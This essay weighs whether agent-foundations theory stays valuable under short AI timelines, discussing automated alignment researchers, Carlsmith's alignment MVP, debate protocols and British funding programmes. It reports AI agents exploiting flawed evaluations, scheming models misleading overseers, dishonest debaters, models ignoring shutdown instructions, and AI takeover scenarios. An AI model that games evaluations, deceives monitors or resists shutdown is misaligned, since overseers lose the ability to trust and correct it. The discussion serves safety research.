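Experiments give some evidence on whether AI researchers work better with human directions, though only on problems with a measurable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can teach it. They scored each method from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on the correct answers). In one version, each agent started with a different research direction. Those agents improved faster and together reached 0.97, whereas two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week.

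The directions were deliberately vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was advised to use interpretability tools and another to consider giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. Telling the agents what steps to follow also hurt their progress badly. So a rough hint about where to look helped more than detailed supervision, as Nesov's argument predicts. But the hints may have helped only by getting the agents to try different ideas, which may not take much human insight.

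The later study of ten faults in language models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, seems to count against him. They compared 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

However, every agent in that study first read a survey of the published research, so even the agents without a human idea had years of human work to draw on. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison therefore tests only whether it matters who sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. In a subject like agent foundations, unfinished agendas would make up a large part of any such survey. Nesov could reasonably say that AI researchers will need little guidance from living theorists as long as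 the theorists have written down what they know.

Humans also supplied the scores in both studies. Wen and colleagues expect the hard part of alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations, and they found that agents exploit a flawed evaluation. On mathematical tasks, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In agent theory, definitions like those in the off-switch game have to serve as the evaluation, and an AI researcher that finds loopholes in a benchmark would probably find them in a definition too.

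### Charbel-Raphaël's objections

In the fullest criticism of Nesov's post, a commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, granted that a half-finished decision theory paper is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he thought that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful.

He gave no calculation for that figure. Counting labour alone, the discount in the example above would be 50, so a discount of ten already gives theory some credit for directing AI researchers. Whether theorists should change their work depends on what theory was worth before the discount. If a year of theory used to be worth three years of other safety work, it is now worth about a third of a year, and most theorists should do something else. If it used to be worth thirty years, it is still worth three. People who think that superintelligence cannot be made safe without such a theory will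 put its earlier worth nearer thirty, so the discount will not change their minds.

Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that agent foundations is heading in the right direction. If its ideas are wrong, giving them to AI researchers could entrench them, so he would rather give less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. In the study by Chen and colleagues, however, bad starting ideas did little harm when a score could expose them. For three of the seven faults on which humans offered ideas, no human idea scored above zero. Yet the runs that began from human ideas did about as well overall as the others, since the agents were free to abandon an idea after giving it a fair try.

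Theory has no such score, so the worry is more serious there. The best protection is to give AI researchers the assumptions along with the result. An AI researcher given the off-switch theorem along with Neth's objections knows which parts are doubtful, and is much less likely to entrench a mistake than one given only the slogan "uncertain machines are safe machines". Charbel-Raphaël's preference for fewer and better directions is similar, and a theorist could adopt it without giving up theory.

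Nesov's reasoning also applies to too many ideas. Knight Lee asked whether it extends to ideas as extravagant as emulating a human brain without scanning one, and ChristianKl answered that people still have to tell good ideas from bad. That seems right, because Nesov explains why an unfinished idea can be useful, but people need a separate reason to think agent foundations is one of the good ones.

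Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have invested in slow theory would welcome an argument for continuing it. An argument can be sound whatever its supporters' motives, but how they work is a fair test of whether they believe it. Those who do should be writing down definitions and known failures, leaving routine proofs for later and learning to direct AI researchers. A theorist who cites Nesov but works exactly as before is probably rationalising.

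His most practical objection was that if powerful AI is months or a few years away, time spent on theory is taken from empirical safety work on existing systems or from policy. One reply is that AI systems are taking over the measurable work first. Chen and colleagues estimate that their agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen and colleagues argue that people busy with clearly defined problems have no time for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment", and they hope automation will free people to pursue them. On this view, the human head start in empirical work is also becoming less valuable.

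That reply works only if AI researchers have time to do both jobs. Today's systems need safeguards before anyone can rely on later ones to develop a theory, and there is no obvious way to automate policy work. If a few years remain, it makes sense for some people to prepare theory for AI researchers. If only months remain, AI researchers may never get to the theory, and anyone who can do useful work on current systems or on policy should do that instead.

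## The view that automating empirical research should come first

Nesov wants human theorists to prepare directions for AI researchers. Others think most of this preparation can wait. They would first automate empirical alignment research and then use the resulting AI systems on conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. If they are right, human theory matters less, because AI researchers will do far more of it later and people will have better ways to judge the results by then.

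### Dewey's doubts about MIRI's theory

An early form of this view dates from before AI systems could do research. In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had given money to MIRI. He assessed what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He and others spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed reasons for doing this work. The most convincing case he found was that people who do not understand how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even a small mistake could be catastrophic once the system is too capable for anyone to intervene.

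Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of nobody who had used a complete theory of this kind to fix or design a real AI system, and few AI researchers championed the work. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research, and about 10% after accounting for the alternatives.

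Dewey instead favoured training a system to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a chain of steps that people endorsed. The system would not have to copy human judgment perfectly. Dewey quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who compared a correct understanding of human preferences to the centre of a large crater. Christiano argued that a system that lands anywhere inside the crater will ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and that this will eventually bring it to the centre.

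Dewey also gave a reason to postpone theory. He thought that if a lack of basic understanding is dangerous, some of the problems will probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers can then see which theory they need. He acknowledged that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

Soares replied that without the theory, designers would have to guess at many key decisions. He cited the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice still causes security holes. Programmers learned of the mistake through experience, but by then a great deal of software depended on it, so relying on learning from early failures is risky.

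Dewey thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of his day. Today's leading systems do descend from that machine learning, which favours his view on this point. Despite his doubts, he wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, since few others would do the work and a 10% chance seemed worth funding.

### A minimum viable product for alignment

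Dewey was comparing human theorists with human machine-learning researchers. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that AI systems do the research instead. His minimum viable product (MVP), meaning a first version with just enough in it to be useful, would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors.

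Leike thought that humans might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment on their own, but that building a helpful research system is a smaller task. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal all its knowledge as long as some of its output was useful. He did not assume that people would have any fundamentally new ideas about alignment, which agent foundations researchers are trying to provide.

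He relied on the claim that judging work is often easier than producing it. An AI system could generate a million alignment ideas, and people, perhaps with AI help, would pick out the best. He added that if people cannot recognise good proposals, they will not adopt good ones from human theorists either.

How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one idea in a thousand is sound, and that a judge accepts 90% of the sound ideas and 1% of the unsound ones. Out of a million ideas, the judge accepts 900 sound ones and 9,990 unsound ones, so only 8% of the accepted ideas are sound. A second check with the same error rates raises the share to 89% if its mistakes are independent of the judge's. An experiment can provide that independent check, which a second person who shares the judge's assumptions usually cannot, so it makes sense to start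 with research that experiments can test.

OpenAI soon adopted the plan. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode, the company set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to figure out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher as capable as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he thought the approach was "pretty likely" to work. OpenAI had been more guarded in 2022, when it warned, in a passage the blogger dmm quotes, that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

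### Why an alignment MVP is the better target

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the idea much more fully in 2025, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He worries that AI systems will greatly speed up AI development. If safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans at that point, it will fall behind unless there is very little of it to do.

Carlsmith sets a higher bar than Leike. His alignment MVP safely performs every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one on which humans do all the research and one on which they first build an MVP and finish the work with its help. His argument runs as follows:

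1. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Some weaker systems would count too, and they should be no harder to align.
2. Anyone who can build an aligned superintelligence can therefore build an alignment MVP.
3. Anyone who can finish the research without an MVP can also finish it with one.
4. The MVP route is therefore open whenever the humans-only route is, and it may be open when the humans-only route is closed.

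This is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the MVP route is better. That depends on how much easier an MVP is to build. Carlsmith grants that some detours waste time, such as building an AI to fold one's laundry. He thinks alignment is different because people would struggle to do it alone, and an MVP would help a great deal and be considerably easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

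The plan also requires a period in which AI systems are good enough to do the research and people are still in control. Carlsmith expects one, since he thinks an AI able to seize control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. One objection in the comments was that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at research. Another was that people built AlphaZero, which is superhuman at board games, without first building an AI that could do research. If superintelligence arrives in the same way, nobody will have such an AI in time. Carlsmith accepted that he might be taking one path of development for granted.

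### Empirical work first, conceptual work afterwards

The requirements for an MVP depend on the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts research by whether people can judge it with a score, with experiments and proofs, or only by thinking about it. He worries most about the last kind, conceptual research. Much of agent foundations is conceptual. Carlsmith notes that the main contribution of formal work is often supposed to be a definition that captures some intuitive idea, and no proof can show that a definition does this.

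He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an MVP without major untestable conceptual advances. He agrees that a safe superintelligence would require deep understanding. But although Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, he doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could check its predictions. He suggests that the people who learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors relied mainly on such testable knowledge.

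Once AI systems can do empirical alignment research as well as top experts, Carlsmith would use them to improve how people judge everything else. They could run many experiments on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One method splits a hard judgment into smaller ones, and another has AI systems debate the question in front of a human.

People can also study the AI doing the research instead of its output. Suppose they can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level. They can train an AI on the easiest problems and test it on the next level. Its performance there is some evidence of how it will do on the problems nobody can grade. Interpretability research might show whether it is trying to get them right. Carlsmith would combine such evidence to decide how far to trust an AI's conceptual work.

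He does not assume that the AIs doing the research will be honest. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of that time were scheming, meaning secretly seeking power while seeming to cooperate. If later models might be scheming, he would first look for a different plan. If developers had to use such models anyway, they could temporarily give them only work that people can check well. A scheming model has less room to mislead people when experiments can contradict it, which is another reason to start with empirical research. AI agents can already do some of this research, as Chen and colleagues showed for faults that have a public benchmark.

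The step from empirical to conceptual research is the weakest in the argument. One commenter pointed out that training may teach an AI to produce what looks good to people. Such an AI would do well at both levels that people can grade and fail at the level they can't. In physics, somebody may eventually learn the answer to the harder problem and discover the failure, but people might never discover it in agent theory, where there is no agreed answer to what a goal is.

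Another commenter argued that even ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Repeating the experiments would only confirm each figure. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment had really measured how long the chemicals take to clear the gap between nerve cells. Carlsmith replied that people could probably test this explanation once an AI had proposed it. The commenter answered that nobody can easily verify an AI's report that a paper is missing nothing. This seems right, and it means people may overestimate automated empirical research too.

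Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face the same difficulty in automating AI development and medicine, and so will spend heavily on solving it. A third commenter doubted that they need to solve it. Someone could give an AI $100,000 and promise to reward it for returning $1 billion, after waiting a year to check for lawbreaking. They would never have to judge the AI's reasoning. A business can discover a bad strategy from its accounts and try another, but nobody could try again after the worst alignment failures.

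### What could still defeat the plan

Carlsmith expects people to need more conceptual research on the full path to superintelligence, and concedes that they may need major conceptual advances even for an MVP. He is more directly worried about practical obstacles than about alignment research being too hard to automate. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Companies may not invest enough staff time, money or computing power. An MVP may also arrive too late to do enough research, so he thinks it is extremely important to hold back AI progress as well.

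Doing conceptual research last leaves even less time for theory. In the earlier example, a theory needs 30 researcher-years, or 31 weeks of AI research. If AI researchers become available a year before superintelligence and spend the first half of that year improving ways to judge conceptual work, they have 26 weeks left for the theory and finish five weeks too late. If human theorists had already done five of the 30 years, the AI researchers would finish just in time. With a second year, they would finish in time even without the human head start.

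Carlsmith does not argue for any particular division of effort. He thinks conceptual work can also help people build the MVP, for example by helping them choose between empirical projects. A theorist who accepts his argument should expect to have less influence, but could still reasonably continue theoretical work.

### Training AI systems to do research that people cannot do

Some critics say that people cannot train an AI to do research they do not know how to do, because it will only learn their mistakes. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes that graders score how an AI changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. The graders would not need to know the right answer to do this.

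Clymer would use questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several AIs in slightly different ways and have them work together to research and debate hard questions, such as whether to release a new model. To test the method, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 and see how much of the later alignment research the AIs rediscover.

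Theorists could adapt this test to agent foundations by giving an AI *The Off-Switch Game* and nothing written after 2016, asking it what is wrong with the theorem, and seeing whether it finds the objections Neth published in 2025. If it did, that would be good evidence that it can criticise a theory as well as people can, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws no human has noticed, which is the ability that matters most if people are to rely on it.

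Clymer admits that his method fails if the AIs are "egregiously misaligned", for instance if they only want the graders' approval. The method requires AIs that start out roughly as honest as human researchers and stay that way as the work gets harder, perhaps by monitoring one another. He thinks AI safety researchers should mainly do empirical work on detecting and avoiding such misalignment in systems near human ability.

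In the comments, Jeremy objected that most trained AIs will have goals that are unsettled or depend on their surroundings, rather than being honest colleagues or schemers. He argued that a group of them correcting one another could move in any direction. Clymer replied that human societies are messy too, yet they often move in reasonable directions over time. Jeremy answered that most groups of people, if told to solve alignment, would eventually decide to do something else. He added that people have long experience with how human goals change but very little with how AI goals change.

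### Can ordinary machine learning reach "real" alignment?

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the more modest claim that AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five to ten times. People would not have to trust them with the big decisions. Jeremy replied that "real alignment involves a human obtaining a deep understanding of intelligence and agency", and that such tasks probably make up too little of the work to give that speed-up.

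Greenblatt's point about speed is that the gain depends on how much of the work AI systems do. If they do 90% of it instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the research goes ten times faster, but if they do half, it goes only twice as fast. Agent foundations involves few machine-learning experiments, so the AI systems Greenblatt describes would hardly speed it up.

Greenblatt replies that safety may not require this deep understanding. He guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, if people did it very well and at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Jeremy thought this could not be right because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there are ten methods, each with a 20% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. If those chances are independent, the risk falls from 50% to about 5%.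 If the methods all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the risk falls only to 40%. Theorists often suspect that empirical methods share a mistaken assumption about what goals are, so they find 40% more realistic.

Greenblatt admitted that this research is hard to verify and that a billion dollars would not simply buy it today. Jeremy took that as a reason to doubt that AI systems could do it either. He was also baffled that almost everyone around him had stopped trying to understand directly how to build a safe AI, and suspected they had stopped because they expected AI systems to do the alignment work.

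### Wentworth's objection to the handoff

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues that people must solve two problems before a safe handoff, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking AI-run alignment research. They must be able to recognise slop, meaning work that looks sound on inspection but is wrong or empty. They must also align the AIs doing the research so that the more powerful systems those AIs build, and those systems' successors, remain aligned. Wentworth thinks these problems are already the core of aligning superintelligence, so people who had solved them would have no hard problem left to hand over.

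If he is right, Carlsmith's four steps are still valid but no longer give a reason to prefer the MVP route. An MVP fit for handoff would be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, but hardly easier either. OpenAI warned of much the same possibility in 2022.

Carlsmith doubts that the two tasks are so similar. He expects superintelligent systems to be more likely to scheme, better at defeating tests, and harder to confine and supervise. He also points out that an MVP does not require a handoff, because people could keep reviewing its work and step in when they saw a problem.

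One commenter worried that if people remain a necessary part of the process, nobody has really automated the research, and it may not go fast enough. For example, suppose that reviewing a piece of theory takes a person a tenth as long as producing it would. The theory that AI researchers could finish in 31 weeks would then take about 3.6 years with one reviewer. Ten reviewers who divided the work perfectly could bring this down to about eleven months, but each would understand only a tenth of the theory.

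Wentworth's objection does not defeat the plan to automate empirical research, because experiments expose much of the slop, and an AI can run experiments without anyone trusting it to design its successors. The objection is much stronger against the second half of the plan, which then leaves conceptual research to AI systems. Unless ways of judging that research improve a great deal first, people will have to either keep reviewing it, which takes time, or trust AI researchers they cannot check. They could do the reviewing if they had several years, but probably not if they had only a few months, in which case his objection comes close to defeating that half of the plan.

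Wentworth's argument does not rule out every handoff. When someone asked in the same discussion whether handing the work to aliens, or to another group of humans, would also be fatal without a full solution, he answered that aliens would get everyone killed, but that with humans it would depend on the details. So a handoff to AI researchers as trustworthy as good human colleagues might be safe without a full solution, and Clymer hopes to train such researchers. Experiments can show to some extent whether AI researchers behave like good colleagues. The agents that exploited flawed evaluations in the study by Wen and colleagues were not yet trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised.

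Experiments alone cannot show how trustworthy AI systems must be when each generation designs a more capable one. Demski and Garrabrant called this problem robust delegation, and people need at least a rough answer to it before they hand research on it over to AI systems. Human work on this part of agent foundations would therefore keep much of its value even if AI systems did nearly all the rest.

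## The view that theorists should aim at results usable soon

Some people think theorists should keep doing theory but choose questions whose answers a regulator, an engineer or an AI company could use within a few years. They accept MIRI's point that time is short, and they do not want to rely on AI systems to finish the research that humans leave undone.

### Theory for regulators

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, made one such proposal when MIRI announced its shift to policy in January 2024. She agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought its longer-term advantage over others was in research. She wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and use its experience in agent foundations to write theoretical frameworks that would support safety standards.

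MIRI was planning to address the public, largely with philosophical arguments. Thiergart thought there was a greater shortage of technical arguments that could persuade governments' scientific advisers, regulators and the people who make decisions at AI companies. She expected more from those companies, and from agreement among academics, than from new regulation in the next one to three years. One problem she named for the first year or two was how to regulate by measurement in a scientifically sound way.

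The shutdown tests in *ShutdownMod* show why it is hard to base a rule on a test score. Suppose a regulator allowed models to ignore a genuine stop instruction at most 1% of the time. Taken together, the seven models would have passed on one set of programming tasks and failed on the other. Someone first has to work out which situations a test must cover, and that is partly a question for theory.

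MIRI's theorists left five months after Thiergart's note and took their experience with them.

### Preparing to supervise AI researchers

In a comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic argues that theorists who expect AI systems to continue their work should now be convincing the laboratories that the research is worth running and putting themselves in a position to supervise AI agents. He thinks there may be a period when agents carry out research very well but manage it badly, and when the leading companies are eager to hire human experts to direct large numbers of them. A theorist without recognisable credentials or good relations with those companies would probably miss that chance.

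Jurkovic's advice to delay engineering-heavy projects follows from the same expectation. If software that takes a year to build today will take a week once agents can write it, a theorist loses little by waiting, unless the theory needs the software in the meantime. Jurkovic admits that his recommendations conflict, since a substantial engineering project may be what impresses a company.

John Wentworth disagreed about how much the companies matter. He expects models nearly as good as the best to remain on sale to everyone, so he thinks theorists should learn to use AI systems that do research productively themselves. On either view, theorists need practice with current AI systems, which pure mathematics does not provide.

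### Adding experiments to theory

Cole Wyeth moved partly towards applied work when he began a doctorate in computer science. He had spent a couple of years mostly studying AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every world a computer could simulate. In *Suggestions for net positive LLM research* he asked for applied projects on language models, but he intended to keep at least half his time for agent foundations. His supervisor was pushing him towards language models, and he wanted practical skills for their own sake. He also thought he was well placed for a job at Google DeepMind, but even its safety team seemed to require impressive machine-learning engineering.

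These reasons are mostly about careers, and they fit Jurkovic's advice about credentials. One person who answered Wyeth instead addressed the research itself, arguing that any theory of intelligence has to fit both language models and whatever more general systems follow them, so Wyeth could use language models to test ideas from agent foundations. For example, if language models lack goals in the full sense, a theorist should be able to explain how they achieve any.

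Alex Altair says he already aims at something like this, a theory of agency that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". This is in some tension with his remark in *Agent foundations* that existing models do not display what he is trying to understand. A sceptic replied that he would like to see such predictions, and that the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models with real systems had made him doubt that the models were relevant. He compared the field to string theory, in which physicists try to explain ordinary particles by reasoning about extreme energies.

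Another theorist offered what they called a very loose counterexample. They had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, with no extra training, on the kind of data for which Solomonoff induction is ideal, and they reported that the models did. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs.

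So the sceptic's "none" is slightly too strong. But this prediction is about how systems learn, while the hope that agent foundations will make AI safer depends mainly on results about goals, shutdown and delegation. The sceptic's complaint still holds for those subjects.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. It began in 2024 with an ambitious plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would use scientific models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's planners hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. Theorists were to develop a mathematical language in which people could describe the world and state what counts as safe.

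AI progress soon made part of the plan seem unnecessary. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the specialised machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he was about to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably find no team worth funding. When a colleague suggested stopping this part of the plan immediately, he quickly agreed.

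Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that she published in May 2026 after succeeding Dalrymple, reports that the £18 million went to the part of the programme that contains the theory. Faster progress therefore brought more money to the mathematics and its tools, and took it from machine learning. (That part also pays for software, ways for people to review proofs, and social science, so the theorists did not get it all.)

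The purpose of the mathematics changed too. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient. ARIA had planned a further round of funding for uses in physical systems such as energy networks. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped that round because AI had advanced faster than it projected, which disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. It turned instead to cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and, as Dalrymple had pointed out, people find out much sooner whether something works. By September 2026 the page invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

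The theorists still have the ambitious task of finding one mathematical framework that can describe very different systems together, such as the switches, physics, random demand and neural networks in a power grid. The framework should cover cases in which nobody can justify a single probability, which infra-Bayesianism is also meant to handle. Ammann compares the aim with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases, and calls this part of the programme a set of "long-horizon technical bets". But the programme ends in 2027, about nineteen months after she wrote that, a period MIRI's theorists would not consider long.

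ARIA's theorists can also avoid the hardest problem in *Embedded Agency*. One safety condition Ammann has in mind limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. For example, an AI controlling a power grid must not make a blackout more likely than it would be if the AI left the grid alone. Engineers can check this because, like Alexei with his video game, they are outside the system they are modelling, and they can run their model of the grid with and without the controller. An agent that reasons about its own behaviour would have to work out what would happen "if I did nothing", which raises the same difficulty that made a program take five dollars instead of ten. ARIA can produce useful results without solving that problem, but those results will therefore not help much with an agent like Emmy.

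### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, started a fund for alignment research on 30 July 2025, with initial funding of over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The institute's alignment team had already planned how to bring outsiders into the field. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described the method, which is to start from the claim that a system is safe, break it into smaller claims and let specialists work on these in parallel. Proofs and experiments would show whether a specialist had succeeded.

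One example is debate between AI systems, in which developers reward the system that convinces a human judge, in the hope that honesty is the better strategy. In a 2025 version by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system supports a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each of these is to be true. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first system's claims are mostly correct once neither side can gain by changing its strategy. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* turns those conditions into separate problems. These include whether a different protocol can reduce the extra computing power the second system needs, how to tell whether pieces of evidence from an AI are independent, as the proof requires, and whether the protocol can stop the systems from exploiting human judges' systematic mistakes. A mathematician who has never thought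 about AI could start on the first problem quickly, and others could check the answer.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* has a "Moonshots" section that asks for entirely different ways to build advanced AI safely. For further reading, it recommends work by Appel and Kosoy, the inventors of infra-Bayesianism. The page lists ten subproblems for debate and none for moonshots. It cautions against reading this as a ranking, since the level of detail mostly depends on what the institute and its collaborators have worked on. Even so, applicants with a moonshot have to define their own research problem.

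In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 grants and, with new partners including OpenAI, a total of £27 million in funding. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 42 countries. Assessors judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and "actionability". Theory did well enough under these criteria, and one grant went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape behaviour. The group will study, among other things, how designers can influence an AI system by deciding what it remembers and forgets.

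UK AISI had expected to take applications again in summer 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Several of the people who ran the fund have since started a nonprofit, Resolution, with researchers from another theory group, Timaeus. They expect that some deep ideas from long-term agendas, including agent foundations, can improve present language models when combined with other methods. They also concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that he still wants theorists because companies run experiments on the models they have, none of which is superintelligent. A theorist can write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask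 whether a method of supervising it would work. Irving said nobody can currently prove that any method in use would work, even in a toy setting.

### What a delivery date leaves out

The main objection to this view is that theorists who choose problems they can solve soon may leave out the ones that made theory necessary. People wanted agent foundations because they expected very capable agents to raise problems that work on weaker systems would miss, and those problems are likely to take the longest to solve.

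Suppose, with made-up numbers, that theorists have a 60% chance of answering an easy question within three years, and that the answer would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. They have a 5% chance of answering a hard question, which would lower the risk by 20 points. On average, work on the easy question lowers the risk by 0.6 points and work on the hard one by 1 point, but a funder who requires at least an even chance of success will pay only for the easy one. If the chance of answering the hard question were 2%, work on it would lower the risk by only 0.4 points on average, and the funder would be right to choose the easy one. Such a requirement therefore does the most harm when a question is important and the chance of answering it is small but not tiny. The more hopeful theorists see agent foundations in roughly this way.

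ARIA's experience supports the objection. It first planned to reduce the dangers of powerful AI directly. Because time was short, it moved to secure software, which is valuable but less directly related to what a powerful agent will try to do. Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Agent foundations researchers want to know what makes an agent steerable, whereas ARIA plans to monitor how well other people's alignment methods continue to work.

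The Alignment Project is weaker evidence for the objection. Its organisers say they deliberately chose areas the safety community underrates, which a funder interested only in quick results would be unlikely to do. Practical work on debate has also led researchers to a hard question. Irving says Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed one flaw in the rules after another until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake, and the judge would believe it. Researchers later modelled this problem theoretically, but Irving says they still have no good solution.

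The history of science gives some support to both sides. Sadi Carnot was interested in steam engines and Claude Shannon worked for a telephone company, and each produced a theory far more general than the machines that prompted it, so practical aims evidently do not prevent deep results. But neither man had a deadline set by other people's progress, as agent theorists would if powerful AI were to arrive soon.

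Much of the conflict disappears if theorists aim to show what will fail. Soares and colleagues did not solve the shutdown problem, but engineers can use their proof about fixed rewards years before anyone knows what would work. Irving hopes to give companies similar advice, backed by a proof or small experiment showing that one training method fails at some obstacle and another overcomes it. AISI's complexity agenda lists impossibility results as a goal alongside guarantees. Theorists can look for such results in the hardest problems, including trust between an agent and its more capable successor, and produce something useful even if the problem stays unsolved.

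But negative results do not show how to build a safe successor, and a company in a hurry may learn that its method fails and use it anyway. Some theorists therefore have to keep working on how to build a safe successor, even if they cannot say when they will finish. Funders who choose projects by feasibility will rarely pay for this work, so it would be a mistake for every funder to adopt this view, even if most theorists would do well to follow it.

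## The view that theory insures against slow or paused AI progress

One reason to fund agent theory, even when theorists cannot say when they will finish, is that they may have plenty of time. AI progress could stall, or governments could slow it down. A finished theory of agents might then prevent a catastrophe that other methods would not. People can fund theory as a hedge even if they think a long wait for transformative AI is unlikely. They only have to think it likely enough, and theory useful enough if it happens, to justify some spending now.

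The hedge depends on giving long timelines significant probability, whereas Nesov points out that his argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* does not.

*Why I funded PIBBSS* uses this reasoning in explaining a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that mainly supports basic research. The funder thought some of this research was unlikely to pay off but might be critical if alignment MVPs do not work, or if there is more time before AGI than the funder expects. The funder still preferred the mixture at MATS, another alignment research programme, where technical work is split about evenly between basic and applied research. The funder's reasoning supports giving theory some funding without making it the main priority.

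### When forecasters expect powerful AI

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, uses three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. It is the closest of the three to transformative AI.

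The group's forecasts changed a lot during 2026. By April its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts much further. The newsletter essay *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed with the direction of the change but not with all of it.

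| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *Quickly, There’s No Time*, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

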